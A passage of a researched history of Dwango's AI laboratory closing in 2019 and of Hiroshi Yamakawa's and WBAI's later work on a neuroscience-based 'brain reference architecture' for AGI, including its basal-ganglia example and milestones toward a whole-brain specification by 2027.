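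The laboratory closed in March 2019. An insider blamed the parent company's slump, and its results make this believable. The annual report mentions costs for reviewing and withdrawing from businesses but does not name the businesses, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the explanation. A conference paper from June 2019 still gave the laboratory as an affiliation, perhaps because it was submitted before the closure.

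A slump explains why Dwango wanted savings, but not why it closed this laboratory and kept Media Village. It may have done so because Niconico could use Media Village's work, or because the laboratory's main supporter had lost the group presidency a month earlier, but there is no direct evidence for either reason.

Soon afterwards, in April 2019, Dwango became a subsidiary of the publisher Kadokawa. In July, according to the group's annual report of June 2026, the holding company took over the publisher's business and name, and the group dropped "Dwango" from its English name, as it had from its Japanese name in October 2015. Dwango remains a wholly owned subsidiary and made a net profit of 6.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026.

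### Yamakawa and WBAI after 2019

When the laboratory closed, WBAI lost its office and moved into space provided by Garm, a robotics start-up. Although WBAI had not been independent of Dwango, it was a separate legal entity and could therefore continue without the company.

Yamakawa joined Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo that summer as a project researcher, one of its 68 members. Matsuo had earlier been a visiting researcher at Yamakawa's laboratory. Yamakawa's new subject was world models, in which a system uses its experience to build a representation of its surroundings that does not depend on any one task.

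In December 2019 Yamakawa suggested online that the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human control, might mark the limit of evolution's usual strategy of independent organisms, diversity and local competition. This was a darker idea than his position four years earlier, when he had treated diversity as a condition of human survival. The evolutionary linguist Kazuo Okanoya and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase joined the argument that followed, and WBAI arranged a seminar on it for March 2020.

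WBAI returned to the gap that had held back its technical work in 2016. By 2021 Yamakawa was proposing a "brain reference architecture", a design document that people who know neuroscience would write and programmers without that knowledge could follow. The first layer maps which groups of neurons send signals to which others. The second layer is a diagram of software components, each with a proposed function, and must be consistent with the map.

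His example is the basal ganglia. On the map, neurons in the substantia nigra send dopamine to the striatum. In the component diagram, the substantia nigra becomes a part that calculates the difference between expected and actual reward, and the striatum becomes a part that estimates the value of each action. The dopamine connection becomes the error signal between them. The map also helps developers combine programs written for different tasks. If two programs each have a component for the same brain circuit, developers know which pieces to compare and merge.

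This plan is much more practical than the 2014 list of modules, but the second layer is still guesswork for most of the brain. Yamakawa calls the diagrams hypothetical because matching the anatomy does not guarantee that a proposed function is correct. He set out four milestones: a map of nearly the whole brain, component diagrams to match it, integrated software, and finally a search for AGI by running and revising that software in a virtual world. He accepted that something might still be missing even when every part seemed to work together.

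A Japanese government grant also supported the 2021 paper. The paper does not give a date for Dwango's funding, so the money may have come before the laboratory closed. WBAI has since aimed to finish a first design specification for the whole brain by 2027, which would roughly complete the first two milestones. It is unclear how much of the specification was ready by late 2026.
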